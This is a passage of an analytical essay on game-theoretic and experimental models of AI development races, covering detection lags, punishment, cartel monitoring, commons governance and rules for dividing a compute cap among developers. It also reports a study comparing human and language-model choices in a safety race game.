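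More teams usually increase the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the probability of disaster is 80% for two teams and 90% for five, compared with 70% and 88% if no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be harmful. By contrast, Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. An agreement needs enough information to detect cheating, but rivals can also learn from that information how close the race is.

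### Races in which developers copy one another

In evolutionary models, developers tend to copy others that have done better rather than work out their best strategy. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), identical developers meet in pairs and either take safety precautions or ignore them. Those that ignore them move faster by a factor s but lose everything with probability p.

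When the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way, developers as a group do better with precautions if s(1 − p) is less than 1. At a speed advantage of 1.5, this means a risk above 33%. But precautions spread through copying only at a much higher risk. Suppose half of a developer's opponents are safe and half unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with the safe half and loses to the unsafe half, so it gets a quarter of the prize on average. An unsafe developer beats the safe half and shares with the unsafe half, so it gets three quarters of the prize on average, multiplied by s(1 − p). The safe developer does better only if s(1 − p) is below one third, which means a risk above 78% at the same speed advantage. Between 33% and 78%, all developers would gain from a rule requiring precautions, but without the rule they gradually abandon precautions.

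Han and colleagues count only the developers' own payoffs. In their model, ignoring precautions is the better choice when the risk of disaster is below 33%. That conclusion would be hard to accept if the disaster also struck people outside the industry. In long races, where current earnings matter more than the final prize, precautions spread more easily, sometimes even when developers would be better off taking risks.

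*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks, where developers compete with and copy only those they are connected to. The results hardly change if every developer has the same number of connections, but unsafe development becomes less common in short races if a few developers have many connections and most have few. In these races, the well-connected developers tend to take precautions, and others copy them.

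A regulator could then have a large effect by targeting a few developers. In simulations of short races, unsafe development fell sharply when the best-connected developers always took precautions. In long races, when the single best-connected developer (0.1% of the population) always took precautions, all the others usually became safe, but this also suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited them.

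The advantage of unequal connections nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of connections. The advantage therefore depends on well-connected developers earning more because they take part in more races. The simulations also include 100 to about 1,000 developers, whereas only a handful of companies compete at the front of AI development. A large cloud company with many partners might influence smaller developers, but it is less clear that its closest rivals would copy it.

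### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race online, and analysed data from 338 participants. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points than the safe one, whatever the other player did. Starting with the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

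A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A small lead was therefore very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, one unsafe choice was enough to win, and it carried a risk of only 10% even in the 90% group.

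Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. An evolutionary model of the same game, with little randomness in whom players copy, predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The model fits the human data better when copying is mostly random, which limits how much it explains.

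The paper's title refers to a pattern the researchers found afterwards. Players chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so. If a player was level with their opponent and had just played safe, the opponent's unsafe choice made the odds about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

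The experiment gives some evidence that one developer's breach leads others to follow. It can't show which companies would breach a shared cut, because all players started in equal positions with the same costs, and those who fell behind did so partly through their own choices. Players couldn't negotiate or sign an agreement, and an accident hurt only the winner. Executives answer to investors and regulators, and have far more time and information than someone playing a short online game.

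In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the human data with 60 records of play from each of seven language models in the same two-player game. The comparison covers the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

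People varied much more than any single model. A computer analysis sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it hardly reacted to its opponent's previous move, which was the best predictor of human choices.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither became steadily less safe as competitors were added. The payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of competition. With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front. When its instructions described a risk-taking executive,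 it made unsafe choices more often in front than in last place, possibly because the players that took the most risks had moved into the lead.

A language model may also choose a valid move without understanding the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report this test for the seven models in the comparison. Instructions affected the models' choices far more than attitudes to risk affected people's. When the instructions described the most risk-taking executive instead of the most cautious one, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the companies that built these models would behave. A company that asked such a model for advice on a shared cut could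 also get a different answer by describing itself differently.

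## Leaders, followers and the time it takes to notice a breach

In most of the race models above, developers chose a pace once and kept to it. Real developers can change pace at any time, and their rivals can respond once they notice. The detection lag is the time between a defection and when others can see it and respond. It matters more in a race than in a market. A developer that cheats on a price agreement loses its advantage when the others cut their prices, but a developer that secretly trained a stronger model still has the model after the others respond.

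### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger unless the more capable firm is above the threshold. While it is, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

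A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of

e^(αA − βB),

so α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, the safety threshold moves at 0.5, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ.

Consider a leader that has just reached the threshold. If it moves at the speed of safety for 0.02 time units instead of racing, it ends up 0.01 units less capable, which lowers all its later profits by about 2%. In return it avoids a disaster risk of 0.02λ. Slowing down therefore pays, even against a rival that never slows down, if λ is above 1. If two firms that are level slow down together, each loses only 1%, because its rival is weaker too. Slowing down together then pays if λ is above 0.5. In general, the two cutoffs are

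(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, two firms that are level at the threshold can't sustain permanent pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing isn't.

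An agreement would help most in the middle range. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 per time unit, permanent pacing is worth 0.4 times a firm's current rate of profit, and mutual racing is worth 0.345 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.1 would be enough to make pacing possible. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

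### When a leader waits for a follower

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader has to decide whether to let it.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold, the follower is 0.1 units behind, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader moves at the speed of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units. Until then the leader's profit stays constant, because the two firms' progress cancels out, and this waiting period is worth 0.150 times its initial rate of profit. If both firms pace from then on, later profit is worth another 0.220. The total of 0.370 is more than the 0.345 the leader would get from racing, so it waits.

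But if the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, waiting is worth only 0.340, so the leader races from the start. If it waited, it would give up its lead for a short period of safety, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in a similar example.

A leader also won't wait if its lead is too large. With these numbers, the largest lead it would give up is about 0.29 units at a hazard of 0.9, and about 0.04 at a hazard of 0.6. Firms won't pace either if safety is too far behind. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms would stop and wait for safety only if they were less than about 0.06 units above the threshold. If they were further above it, they would face too much danger while waiting and would rather have the growth.

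This equilibrium is hard for the leader to accept, because the follower races until the lead is gone. An equal percentage cut would preserve most of the lead, so the leader might accept it more readily, but the follower would have to slow down while still behind.

### Firms with different profits

The firms in these calculations are identical except for their starting positions. Fudenberg and Koh also allow firms' profits to respond differently to progress. As long as the hazard is never high enough to make a firm slow down against a racing rival, firms that start tied can pace permanently if and only if each prefers pacing to mutual racing at every capability level they would reach. They can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. This threat cannot hold a firm that prefers the race, so whether pacing can last depends on the firm that gains least from it.

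Suppose α is 2.5 instead of 2 for the second firm, so that its own progress raises its profit by more, and everything else is the same. The values below are multiples of each firm's current rate of profit.

| | First firm (α = 2) | Second firm (α = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent pacing | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| Mutual racing, hazard 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 |
| Mutual racing, hazard 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 |
| Lowest hazard at which pacing is better | 0.50 | 0.75 |

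At a hazard of 0.6, the first firm prefers pacing but the second does not, so they race. At 0.9, both prefer pacing, though the first firm gains 16% from it and the second only 7%.

In this calculation, the cutoff depends on how fast a firm's profit grows when everyone advances, not on the firm's size. A firm that earned ten times as much at every level of capability would have the same cutoff, because both its options would be worth ten times as much. A developer that depends on selling the strongest model might therefore be harder to keep in a shared cut than a larger one whose parent company earns its money from advertising.

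### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the setup so far, firms see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag L. A new model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to affect profits and danger, only after L time units.

If a firm secretly starts racing, its stronger models appear after a delay of L. Its rival learns of the breach only then, and it takes another L for the rival's own faster progress to show. During that second delay, the defector competes against a rival whose released models are still improving at the slower, safe pace.

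With the original numbers and a hazard of 0.9, we can find the longest lag that sustains pacing in four steps.

1. Before the rival's response shows, the defector's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress and loses 0.5 from its rival's. After subtracting this growth of 1.5 from the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.9, the value of its profit shrinks at a rate of 2.4.
2. Once the rival's faster models are out, growth falls to 2 − 1, or 1, and the value shrinks at a rate of 2.9.
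3. The breach is therefore worth (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9, which is about 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).
4. Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, which gives a lag of about 0.61.

At a hazard of 0.6, the two rates are 2.1 and 2.6, and the breach is worth 0.476 − 0.092e^(−2.1L), which equals 0.4 when the lag is about 0.09. Cutting the hazard by a third therefore shortens the tolerable lag by almost six sevenths. At a hazard of 0.5, no lag is tolerable. At a hazard of 1 or more, any lag is tolerable, because racing would bring no gain even if the rival never responded.

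These time units have no fixed length. If one unit were ten years, the discount rate would be 30% a year, the higher hazard would be 9% a year, and the two lags would be about six years and about ten months. AI revenue has recently grown far faster than the example would allow with ten-year units, and the tolerable lag is shorter when progress raises profit more. The same calculation for the firm with an α of 2.5 gives a lag of 0.15 at a hazard of 0.9, about a quarter of the other firm's 0.61. Inspectors would have to watch the firm with the shorter lag more closely, even though both firms prefer pacing to racing.

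Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company. The first step of Amodei's plan is to give such evaluators permanent access. This would shorten the time it takes to notice a breach only if the evaluators also passed what they found to the other developers or to an authority that could act on it.

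Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good, and whose rivals learn of the stop after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out and stops too. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain. A shorter delay tempts each firm to let the other stop first and to follow only after confirmation. When firms are moderately confident that their rivals are rational, faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only still faster detection restores it.

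### Two countries and growing compute

The time available to respond to a breach may shrink over the course of an agreement, even if inspectors work equally fast throughout. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows this for two countries that pause AI development. The example uses the same takeoff period as Gan's model of competing laboratories. The follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by picking up ideas the leader has developed (diffusion).

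Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is six steps behind and initially moves one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial speed. Gan's full model also gives a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of the pause, when diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

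During the pause, neither country's models improve, but compute still doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes development later in the pause has the same gap to close but more compute to close it with. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it resumed after 12 months, and 5.7 months if it resumed after 24.

Gan then asks whether inspections can deter a secret advance at a price that both countries will pay. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race. The temptation to advance disappears when

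2.5 ≥ 3.2q + 1.0(1 − q),

where q is the chance of escaping discovery until it is too late to respond. This requires q to be at most 68%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of breaches in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable but would let most attempts succeed.

If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and there are w months in which to respond, the chance q that they don't find it in time is e^(−mw). Keeping q below 68% requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement compared with an open race, so m can't exceed 0.056. At that rate, deterrence needs a response time of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer support the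 agreement voluntarily.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff from cooperating after monitoring costs | Payoff from an open race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Cooperation remains possible until month 31.8 if the monitoring cost is halved, but can't begin if it is doubled. If a country needs two months to restart after a finding, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

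An agreement between similar rivals is harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost, but it could if monitoring cost half as much, because the necessary response time would fall to about 3.4 months.

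Unequal stakes have a similar effect because, as with the two firms above, the party that gains least from cooperating determines how long support lasts. If the leader would win 55% of the control at stake in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and support ends at month 10.8. If the leader would win 60%, it ends at month 2.9.

Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Diffusion's 81% share follows from them and from the rest of the model, and nobody has measured it. Gan also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, support can end at month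 12.4.

The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. Cheating is then worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that the catch-up time shrinks during the pause is more robust, since it holds in every variant Gan reports in which the countries have any time to respond at the start.

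Competing companies in one country are probably closer to the case of similar rivals. They hire from each other, and the largest US developers have fairly similar amounts of compute. A shared cut that limited the use of chips but not their purchase would leave every member with a growing ability to break it. Limiting purchases too would slow that growth but make the cut harder to comply with.

### Telling a breach from bad luck

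Inspectors in Gan's model never raise a false alarm, but members of a cartel often have no inspectors and must infer cheating from their own sales. The economist George Stigler treated policing a collusive agreement as a problem of information in a 1964 article, reprinted as Stigler (2010). The commentary *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares it to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20 may just be unlucky, because the result is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the expected number. A player who expects to lose 300 of 1,000 rounds but loses 400 is about 7 standard deviations away and can be almost certain that the die is unfair. Small breaches can therefore go on for a long time before anyone can be sure of them.

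Stigler also observed that buyers differ in how much they order and how urgently. A low price for a large order may reflect lower costs or be a secret price cut. Developers that negotiate privately with large business customers could hide extra output in a similar way.

*Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) shows how firm size affects what rivals can infer. Each firm in the model sees only its own price and sales, and total demand varies from period to period. Suppose three firms with capacities of 50, 30 and 20 charge the same price and divide the buyers in proportion to capacity. If every period has at least 80 buyers, each firm sells at least 80% of its capacity when nobody cheats.

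Small swings in demand are enough to hide cheating by the smallest firm. If it undercuts the others when there are 84 buyers, it sells 20 units and leaves 64 buyers for the other two firms. They sell 80% of their capacity, the same share they would sell with 80 buyers if no one cheated. If the largest firm undercuts instead, the other two sell only 68% of their capacity and know at once that someone has cheated. The largest firm could hide a breach only if demand sometimes reached 90.

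If demand varies evenly between 80 and 85, the three firms can't always tell cheating from weak demand. To deter the smallest firm, they have to start a price war whenever their sales are at or below 81.25% of capacity, which happens in a quarter of the periods in which no firm cheats. The critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the false alarms cost the firms about 7% of their profit. If the two smaller firms had 25 units each, monitoring would be perfect and the critical discount factor would stay at 0.5.

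False alarms would do more harm among AI developers than among colluding firms, because firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but developers can't easily give up the capabilities they gained by racing. Secret training is also hard to detect from sales, so a limit on research compute would need inspections or chip records. Even then, the smallest developer might be the hardest to monitor, because it could breach the limit with fewer chips and less electricity.

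### Who can punish

Detecting a breach achieves little if the other members can't punish the defector. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's progress lowers the other's profit, so the firms can hurt each other. But a large developer may lose almost nothing when a small one speeds up, so the small one may be unable to punish it.

Suppose the small firm's progress has no effect on the large firm's profit (β is 0 for the large firm) and the other numbers are as before. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.5 times the large firm's current rate of profit, and mutual racing is worth 0.526 times. The large firm therefore prefers to race, even if the small firm would detect the breach immediately. It would pace only at a hazard above 1, and at that level it would slow down for its own safety whatever the small firm did. The small firm, with a β of 1, would prefer mutual pacing at any hazard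 above 0.5, but it can't deter the large firm by threatening to race.

The small firm has more influence if it could catch up with a large firm that slowed down, because the large firm would then have a reason to insist on the small firm's participation. But the small firm's threat to return to racing only works against a large firm that is pacing. If the large firm races and stays in front, the small firm's return to racing doesn't add to the danger, because danger in this model depends only on the more capable firm.

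Market models have a similar imbalance. A breach by the largest firm is easy to detect but hard to punish, because a price war threatens that firm less when it has more capacity. A breach by the smallest firm is hard to detect.

Punishing a breach can also be too dangerous for the punisher. In Gan's main example, restarting after a breach is worth 1.0 to a country and waiting only 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. When he replaces the risks in that example with those of the takeoff scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% probability of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart in response to a breach, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk of racing, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. In this version, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

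Developers could use other punishments that don't require racing. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five large US developers, yet its parent company could hurt Anthropic by ending the lease on Colossus 1. The owner of a data centre can have more power over a larger rival than its own models would give it, but would lose the rent by using it. Several small developers could also act together, if their combined progress would take enough customers from the large one. A government's power to fine a developer or withhold chips doesn't depend on the members' relative size, but the government still has to learn of the breach in time.

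## Unequal users of a commons, and how a cut is divided

Even if developers can detect and punish breaches, they still have to agree on how much each gives up. One can think of tolerable risk as a shared resource. If a society accepts a 1% chance per year that AI development ends in catastrophe, every large training run uses up part of that 1%, much as every catch uses up part of a fish stock.

### Who holds back without an agreement

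Suppose three developers would lose 60, 30 and 10 in a shared catastrophe, and each unit of training by any of them raises the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. One more unit then adds 0.06 to the largest developer's expected loss, 0.03 to the middle one's and 0.01 to the smallest's, for a total of 0.10. A self-interested developer considers only the increase in its own expected loss.

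Suppose also that a developer's first unit of training is worth 0.12 to it, and that each further unit is worth 0.01 less than the one before. Without the danger, each developer would train 12 units. With it, the largest stops at 6, because another unit would be worth no more than the 0.06 the developer expects to lose by training it. The middle one stops at 9 and the smallest at 11. The largest developer therefore gives up 6 of the 10 units given up in total, although all three developers are safer as a result.

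The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when a group's members differ in size, the largest often do most of the work for the common good because they have the most to lose, and the small ones benefit while doing little.

But even the largest developer holds back too little. If each developer counted the full 0.10, all three would stop at 2 units, and their training would add 0.6% to the risk instead of 2.6%.

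| | Stake of 60 | Stake of 30 | Stake of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without an agreement | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Training that is best for the three together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the training given up | 0.320 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Value of the lower risk | 1.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Gain from the agreement | 0.880 | 0.145 | −0.295 |

The smallest developer has to cut the most, because it held back the least before, and it benefits least from the lower risk, so it would rather have no agreement. The largest developer gains enough to compensate the smallest almost three times over.

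Olson's claim depends on the large developer having more to lose than the smaller ones but no more to gain. If a better model earned the largest developer six times as much as the smallest, because it had six times as many customers, the higher earnings would exactly offset its higher stake, and all three developers would train 11 units. The claim also fails if the stakes have little to do with company size. People who expect a catastrophe to kill them have about as much to lose whether they run a large company or a small one.

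Large users may also refuse to bear the burden of a cut. According to *Contracting and the Commons*, a book chapter on how users of natural resources reach agreements, large users tend to obstruct a deal if many small users could go on taking as much as they like.

### Experiments with unequal users

*Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which 64 students at the University of Puget Sound played in groups of eight. In each of 20 rounds, they divided their tokens between a private fund that paid 5 points per token and a common fund worth 23X − 0.25X² points in total if the group put in X tokens. Players split the common fund's value in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

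The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the common fund, but players who each maximized their own earnings would put in 8 apiece, or 64 in total. They would get only about 40% of the extra points the fund could have earned them.

Every group played with 10 tokens per player, with 25 per player, and with half the players receiving 10 and half 25. In theory the number of tokens should make no difference, because a selfish player would use only 8. But in the unequal games, players with 25 tokens used more than 8 on average and players with 10 used fewer. The players with 10 tokens earned 13% less than the theory predicted, while those with 25 lost very little.

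This is the reverse of Olson's pattern, but the experiment doesn't test his explanation directly, because a player with 25 tokens could take more from the common fund without having a larger stake in preserving it. The researchers suggest that the large users may have felt entitled to more or cared about staying ahead of the others, but they didn't measure either motive. If leading developers care about staying ahead, they might use more of the tolerable risk than their own profit would justify.

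The students could not negotiate. In groups of identical users, communication works well because everyone can agree to use the same amount. Users with unequal endowments have to agree on whose use to limit and by how much. In *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) tested whether communication also works for them. They assigned endowments at random in one version of the experiment and auctioned them in another. In a third, they again assigned endowments at random, but participants had incomplete and unequal information, whereas in the first version everyone knew the endowments. Hackett and colleagues warn that conflict over the division can cause self-government to fail.

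### Skilled fishers and small oil firms

Outside the laboratory, the users who do best without a limit are often the hardest to bring into an agreement. *Contracting Problems and Regulation* (Johnson and Libecap, 1982) examined this problem among shrimp fishers in Texas. Skilled fishers earn a good income even when anyone may fish, so they demand larger shares before they accept a limit. Suppose a skilled fisher earns 50 and two average ones earn 10 each without a limit, and that a limit would raise their total income from 70 to 120. If they shared it equally, each would get 40. The average fishers would each gain 30, but the skilled one would lose 10 and so would refuse the limit.

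The three could solve this problem by giving the skilled fisher a larger share if they all knew what each of them earned, but often they don't. Libecap (2018) explains in *Douglass C. North* that users who would lose from a new arrangement have trouble proving how much, and that others may hold out for a better offer.

American oil fields show how expensive this can be. Oil moves underground, and a firm owns whatever it pumps out, so firms that share a field drill too many wells and pump too fast. The pressure falls and much of the oil remains trapped. The firms can avoid this by "unitizing" the field, which means one firm operates all of it and the others receive fixed shares of the profit. According to a 1940s trade journal, early unitization was expected to increase the oil recovered from some fields two- to fivefold.

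Yet Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, found that private information often blocked agreement in the seven fields they studied. Each firm knew more about its own part of the field than the others did. A firm that thought its oil was worth more than the public estimate had a reason to wait, and any firm could claim to be in this position. This also made it difficult to pay reluctant firms to join, because nobody could tell how much a firm needed.

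In a companion article, *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) give examples from company records. In the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. The firms in the Slaughter field never agreed on a single unit and ended up with 28. They drilled 427 extra wells, at a cost of about $156 million, to keep oil from crossing the boundaries between units.

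Large firms generally pushed for an agreement because they would receive more of the total gain, while small firms with productive wells held out. Similarly, in the example of the three developers, the largest gained most from an agreement and the smallest lost. Texas gave small firms another reason to refuse by letting them drill more wells per acre.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

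The rules for forming a unit made a large difference.

| | When firms could form a unit | Consent required | Share of 1975 output from units covering a whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | before drilling | majority | 82% |
| Oklahoma | after developing the field | 63%, weighted by acreage | 38% |
| Texas | after developing the field | everyone | 20% |

On federal land, firms usually agreed before they had found any oil. Nobody knew whose part of the field would be best, so they could divide costs and profits by acreage. In Oklahoma, a 63% majority could compel the rest to join, and in 134 of the 261 fields that Libecap and Wiggins sampled, the firms formed a unit without everyone's consent.

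The states also differed in the size and age of their fields. After adjusting for these differences, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that in 1975 the federal rules raised the unitized share by about 59 percentage points compared with Texas, and Oklahoma's rules raised it by about 14. Three jurisdictions are a small sample, but the older federal fields support their explanation. Firms there had drilled before they negotiated, and talks broke down much as they did in Texas.

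AI developers already know a good deal about who is ahead, so they are more like the Texas firms. Each also has private information about its algorithms, unreleased models and what it would lose by slowing down. But nobody knows yet which of them will automate AI research first, so they might find it easier to agree now on a formula that takes effect when a specified capability appears than to negotiate shares after one of them has it.

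Libecap notes that waiting can also make agreement easier, because weaker users drop out and the remaining ones become more alike. But waiting is a poor strategy if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a central authority. She thought this could work even when users were unequal. Wealthy users can help by paying the cost of getting organized, if they want much the same thing as the others. She considered inequality less important than whether users trust one another, understand the resource in the same way, and bear burdens in proportion to their benefits.

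*Contracting and the Commons* summarizes research on irrigation in Nepal, where farmers near the head of a canal could have taken most of the water. They accepted a proportional share because they needed farmers further down to help clear the canal. When the government improved the canals and made this work unnecessary, the upstream farmers took more water and the irrigated area shrank.

Like an upstream farmer, a leading AI developer could take more than its share at little risk to itself. It has more reason to respect a limit if it depends on other members, as Anthropic does when it rents data centres from SpaceXAI. That reason would disappear if it later built enough data centres of its own.

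Ostrom and her colleagues also observed that it is easier to ration a forest than migratory fish, because users can count the trees. Inspectors can likewise count chips, but nobody can measure how much risk a training run adds. A limit therefore has to use compute as a proxy for risk, and some developers will claim their compute is less dangerous than others'.

### Different ways to divide the same limit

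Suppose three developers used 50, 30 and 20 units of compute last year and plan to use 60, 60 and 30 this year. A government limits them to 90 units in total.

| Rule | Largest user last year | Fastest-growing | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of last year's use | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| 60% of planned use | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Equal ceilings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| In proportion to customers' needs (20, 45 and 10 units) | 24 | 54 | 12 |

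Each developer prefers a different rule. A rule based on past use favours the established developer, one based on customers' needs favours the fast-growing developer, and equal ceilings let the smallest carry out its plans in full. Each of the first two rules applies the same percentage to every developer, but the fast-growing developer gets a third more under the rule based on customers' needs.

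Plans are a poor basis for quotas because developers can exaggerate them. If the fast-growing developer claimed it planned to use 120 units instead of 60, its quota would rise from 36 to about 51, and the other two quotas would fall to about 26 and 13. Need is open to argument because it could mean paying customers, hospitals, safety research or a follower's wish to catch up, and a government would have to decide which count.

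In an auction, the government sells 90 allowances, each good for one unit of compute. It doesn't have to judge anyone's past or needs, newcomers can bid, and the public receives the money. But developers with rich parent companies could outbid the others. All developers would also have to pay for something they used to do without needing permission, so they would be unlikely to volunteer for the scheme.

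If developers can trade allowances, the initial division has more effect on who pays than on who uses the compute. Suppose that after trading, three developers use 40, 35 and 15 units, at a price of 2 per allowance. With a quota based on past use, the largest developer sells 5 allowances and earns 10. With equal ceilings, it buys 10 and pays 20. In an auction, it buys all 40 and pays 80. It uses 40 units in all three cases, as long as transaction costs are low, no developer is short of money and none is large enough to influence the price.

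### Building up before the baseline date

A quota based on past use rewards developers for using more before the baseline date. Suppose two developers use 50 units each, and a government announces that next year each may use 80% of what it uses this year. If both run extra chips and raise their recorded use to 75 units, their quotas add up to 120 units, which is more than the 100 they used before the announcement.

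The government could instead fix the total at 80 units and divide it in proportion to past use. If only one developer builds up to 75 units, its quota rises from 40 to 48, and its rival's falls to 32. If both build up to 75, each still gets 40 units but has paid for 25 extra units of computing that it may not have needed.

The reward can be large because one year's use counts for as long as the cut lasts. At a price of 2 per allowance, an extra unit of use in the baseline year brings 0.8 allowances, worth 1.6, in each year of the cut. Over five years this adds up to 8, so a developer could gain by spending anything less than 8 on a unit of useless computing. Serious talk of a future cut might therefore speed up the race for a while.

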